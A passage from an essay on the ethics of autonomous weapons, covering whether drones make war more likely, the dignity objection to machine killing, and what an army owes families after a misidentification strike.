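Going to war more readily has the same effect. A government might have a 10 per cent chance of starting a certain war if it has to risk soldiers, and 40 per cent if it can send drones. Even if the war would involve 1,000 attacks either way, 30 of them wrongful with soldiers and 10 with drones, the expected number of wrongful attacks would rise from 3 (0.1 × 30) to 4 (0.4 × 10). The expected number of lawful killings would also rise.

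Of the 3,000 extra attacks in the table, 2,970 are on lawful targets. If destroying those targets shortened the war, the drones might save lives overall, but anyone who defends the weapon on this ground needs evidence that this would happen. Simpson and Müller, who defend the weapon, call the danger that it could make war easier a serious objection and do not claim to have answered it.

Promises to use a weapon only in narrow circumstances offer limited reassurance. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) notes that supporters of cluster munitions used to describe firing them at military targets in empty deserts. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

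### Is delegated killing wrong in itself?

Some philosophers would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes, and then rejects, the view of Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that nobody can turn moral reasoning into code and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Heyns (2017) writes of "death by algorithm" and denies that a robot's autonomy is comparable to a human being's. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who holds that even hostile treatment must be aimed at the other person as a person.

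Simpson and Müller reply that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, and that people will get used to robots as they got used to artillery. This reply is weak because people can also get used to treating others badly. The artillery example supports a better argument. A gunner who shells a position 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals there. If killing people without considering them individually is always wrong, then much of modern warfare is wrong, not just the use of autonomous weapons.

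The dignity objection is strongest where a person might have acted differently. A soldier may spare an enemy out of pity even when the law allows a shot, and a machine that attacks people by category removes that possibility. Much less is lost when the target is a parked fuel truck with nobody near it. And if soldiers would kill ten more civilians than a more accurate machine would, anyone who refuses the machine for the sake of dignity has to be able to justify that choice to those ten people.

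### What an army owes after an error

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap: nobody is to blame for the harm, nobody can explain the decision to the people it affected, public bodies give citizens no explanation, or nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An army can do something about the last three even when an error is nobody's fault.

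An investigation depends on records made before the launch, so the army should store a copy of the exact software, the target profile, the test results and the name of the officer sending the drone. Engineers can then run the same version on pictures of a water truck with and without dust to find out whether dust changes the result.

Sparrow argues that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. An army that says only "the computer made a mistake" tells them neither. It could instead tell the water truck driver's family that dust had hidden the truck's markings, that nobody had tested the network on dusty trucks, and that a particular officer had chosen that road to cut off a brigade's fuel. The army may have to keep some details secret for a time, but it can usually explain this much without helping the enemy.

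Compensation does not have to wait until somebody is found to blame. Human Rights Watch objects that money alone does not assign blame, deter anyone or recognise victims as people who have been wronged. That is a good reason to continue an inquiry after payment, but not to withhold payment when the inquiry finds that everyone took proper care. Prompt payment is especially important because families can rarely win compensation in court.

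The army should repair the network before the next flight. Once it knows that dust confuses the network, it can no longer treat another driver's death from the same cause as an unforeseeable accident. Engineers should also run the corrected network on recordings of earlier strikes. Some vehicles that analysts recorded as fuel trucks may have been carrying water. If so, the drivers' families have the same claim to an explanation and compensation, even if they do not yet know about the mistake.
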